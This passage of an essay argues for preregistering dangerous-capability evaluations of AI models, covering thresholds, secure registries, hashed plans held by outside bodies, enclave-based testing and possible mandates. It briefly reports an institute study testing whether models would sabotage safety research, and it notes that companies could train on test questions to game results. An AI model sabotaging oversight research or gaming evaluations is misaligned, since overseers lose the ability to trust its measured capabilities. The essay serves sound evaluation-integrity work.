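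*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on thresholds while designing the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, calls for companies to state whether they set their score ranges before or after the run. A company that set them afterwards could still meet this requirement by telling readers so. In the standard's sample wording, a company preregisters with an outside party that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a question about whether a publicly verifiable design registration came before the evaluation was built.

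METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous autonomous capabilities, has published a general protocol for testing them, but not a plan for testing a particular model. METR's *autonomy evals guide* calls the protocol an early working draft. In October 2025 METR also published a summary of its recommendations on OpenAI's tests of the gpt-oss models. If such advice arrives before the experiments, it can improve a test much as reviewers improve a registered report.

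METR came closer to an advance plan in its trial of whether AI tools speed up experienced programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reprints survey background material, written during the trial, that explains how METR intended to estimate the effect. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalysed the 246 tasks and found that the same data support both "19% slower" and "24% more hours", depending on the estimate used, though it calls METR's choice defensible. A dated public copy of the intended method would let readers confirm that METR hadn't chosen between such figures after seeing them.

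None of these documents is a public, time-stamped plan by a company, METR or a government institute to test a named model for dangerous capabilities. Such plans may exist privately. They would help testers stay disciplined, but outsiders couldn't check them.

Secrecy is sometimes justified, because a detailed plan for a biological-weapons test could be dangerous. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore proposes that national AI institutes run a secure registry, with restricted access and an independent review of each plan before data collection. The paper concerns studies of whether AI helps people do harm, where missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm, so it calls for at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. That takes about two thirds more participants than the usual 80%. It also recommends that researchers set in advance how small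 an effect must be to count as safe, so that they can't present an inconclusive result as reassuring.

### Who should hold the plan

These questions matter more when an agent does the testing. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) already uses software built on Petri, a tool in which one AI model probes another, to test whether four models would sabotage safety research. Agents can follow a fixed protocol, though not all do so reliably. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), two models carried out a prescribed security evaluation correctly in all 18 of their runs, and a third failed in 39% of its runs. The agents had no obvious reason to want a particular result, so the study is evidence of their competence but offers little evidence of how they would behave under pressure to produce one.

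The company that made the tested model shouldn't hold the only copy of the plan, since it gains from a good result and could quietly change the threshold. But if the full plan is published early, the company could train the model on the test questions, or the model could pick them up from the internet. It seems best for an outside body to keep the plan and publish only its hash until the test is over. The same body could choose the test questions after the company has fixed the model version, and apply the registered threshold to the score.

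Parts of this arrangement have precedents. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared several medical AI systems, including one made by OpenEvidence. The company helped design the data collection, carried it out and paid the people who rated the answers. Researchers unaffiliated with the company wrote the statistical plan, and one of them analysed the data without knowing which system was which. The company therefore could not choose the analysis, but it could still have influenced the choice of questions and raters.

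*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which neither side had to trust the other. Anthropic supplied a model, and the UK institute supplied biology questions and the testing code. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can prove what software it runs, hid the questions from Anthropic and the model's parameters from the institute. It also issued certificates showing that it had run only the code both had approved. The test took less than two hours, but testing larger models this way will need more development. If the approved code also contained the threshold and reported the verdict, neither side could change the threshold after seeing the score.

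A government institute would be well suited to hold companies' test plans. When it runs a test itself, it should send a hash of its plan to an outside time-stamping service, because it, like the companies, may have reasons to prefer one result.

### Should registration be compulsory?

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams argue that policymakers can't govern AI well if much of the research they rely on is unreliable, and they call a preregistration mandate a viable way to improve that research. They note that AI venues don't require registration and that publishers and reviewers would have to agree to a change. Vaccaro proposes starting by requiring authors to say whether they registered and, if not, why, and wants funders to consider making registration a condition of grants.

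The case for a general mandate relies mostly on evidence from other sciences, where registration without a detailed plan has achieved little. Comparing papers with their registered plans would also be a huge task. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams count 818,642 publications in information and computer science in 2024, up 72% from 2019. Without these checks, a mandate could produce many vague registrations.

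A narrower rule would be easier to enforce. It could apply only to tests that companies cite when they decide to release a model, and require them to register the exact model version, prompts, number of attempts, grader and threshold in advance. There are far fewer of these tests than research papers, and an error in one of them could do more harm.
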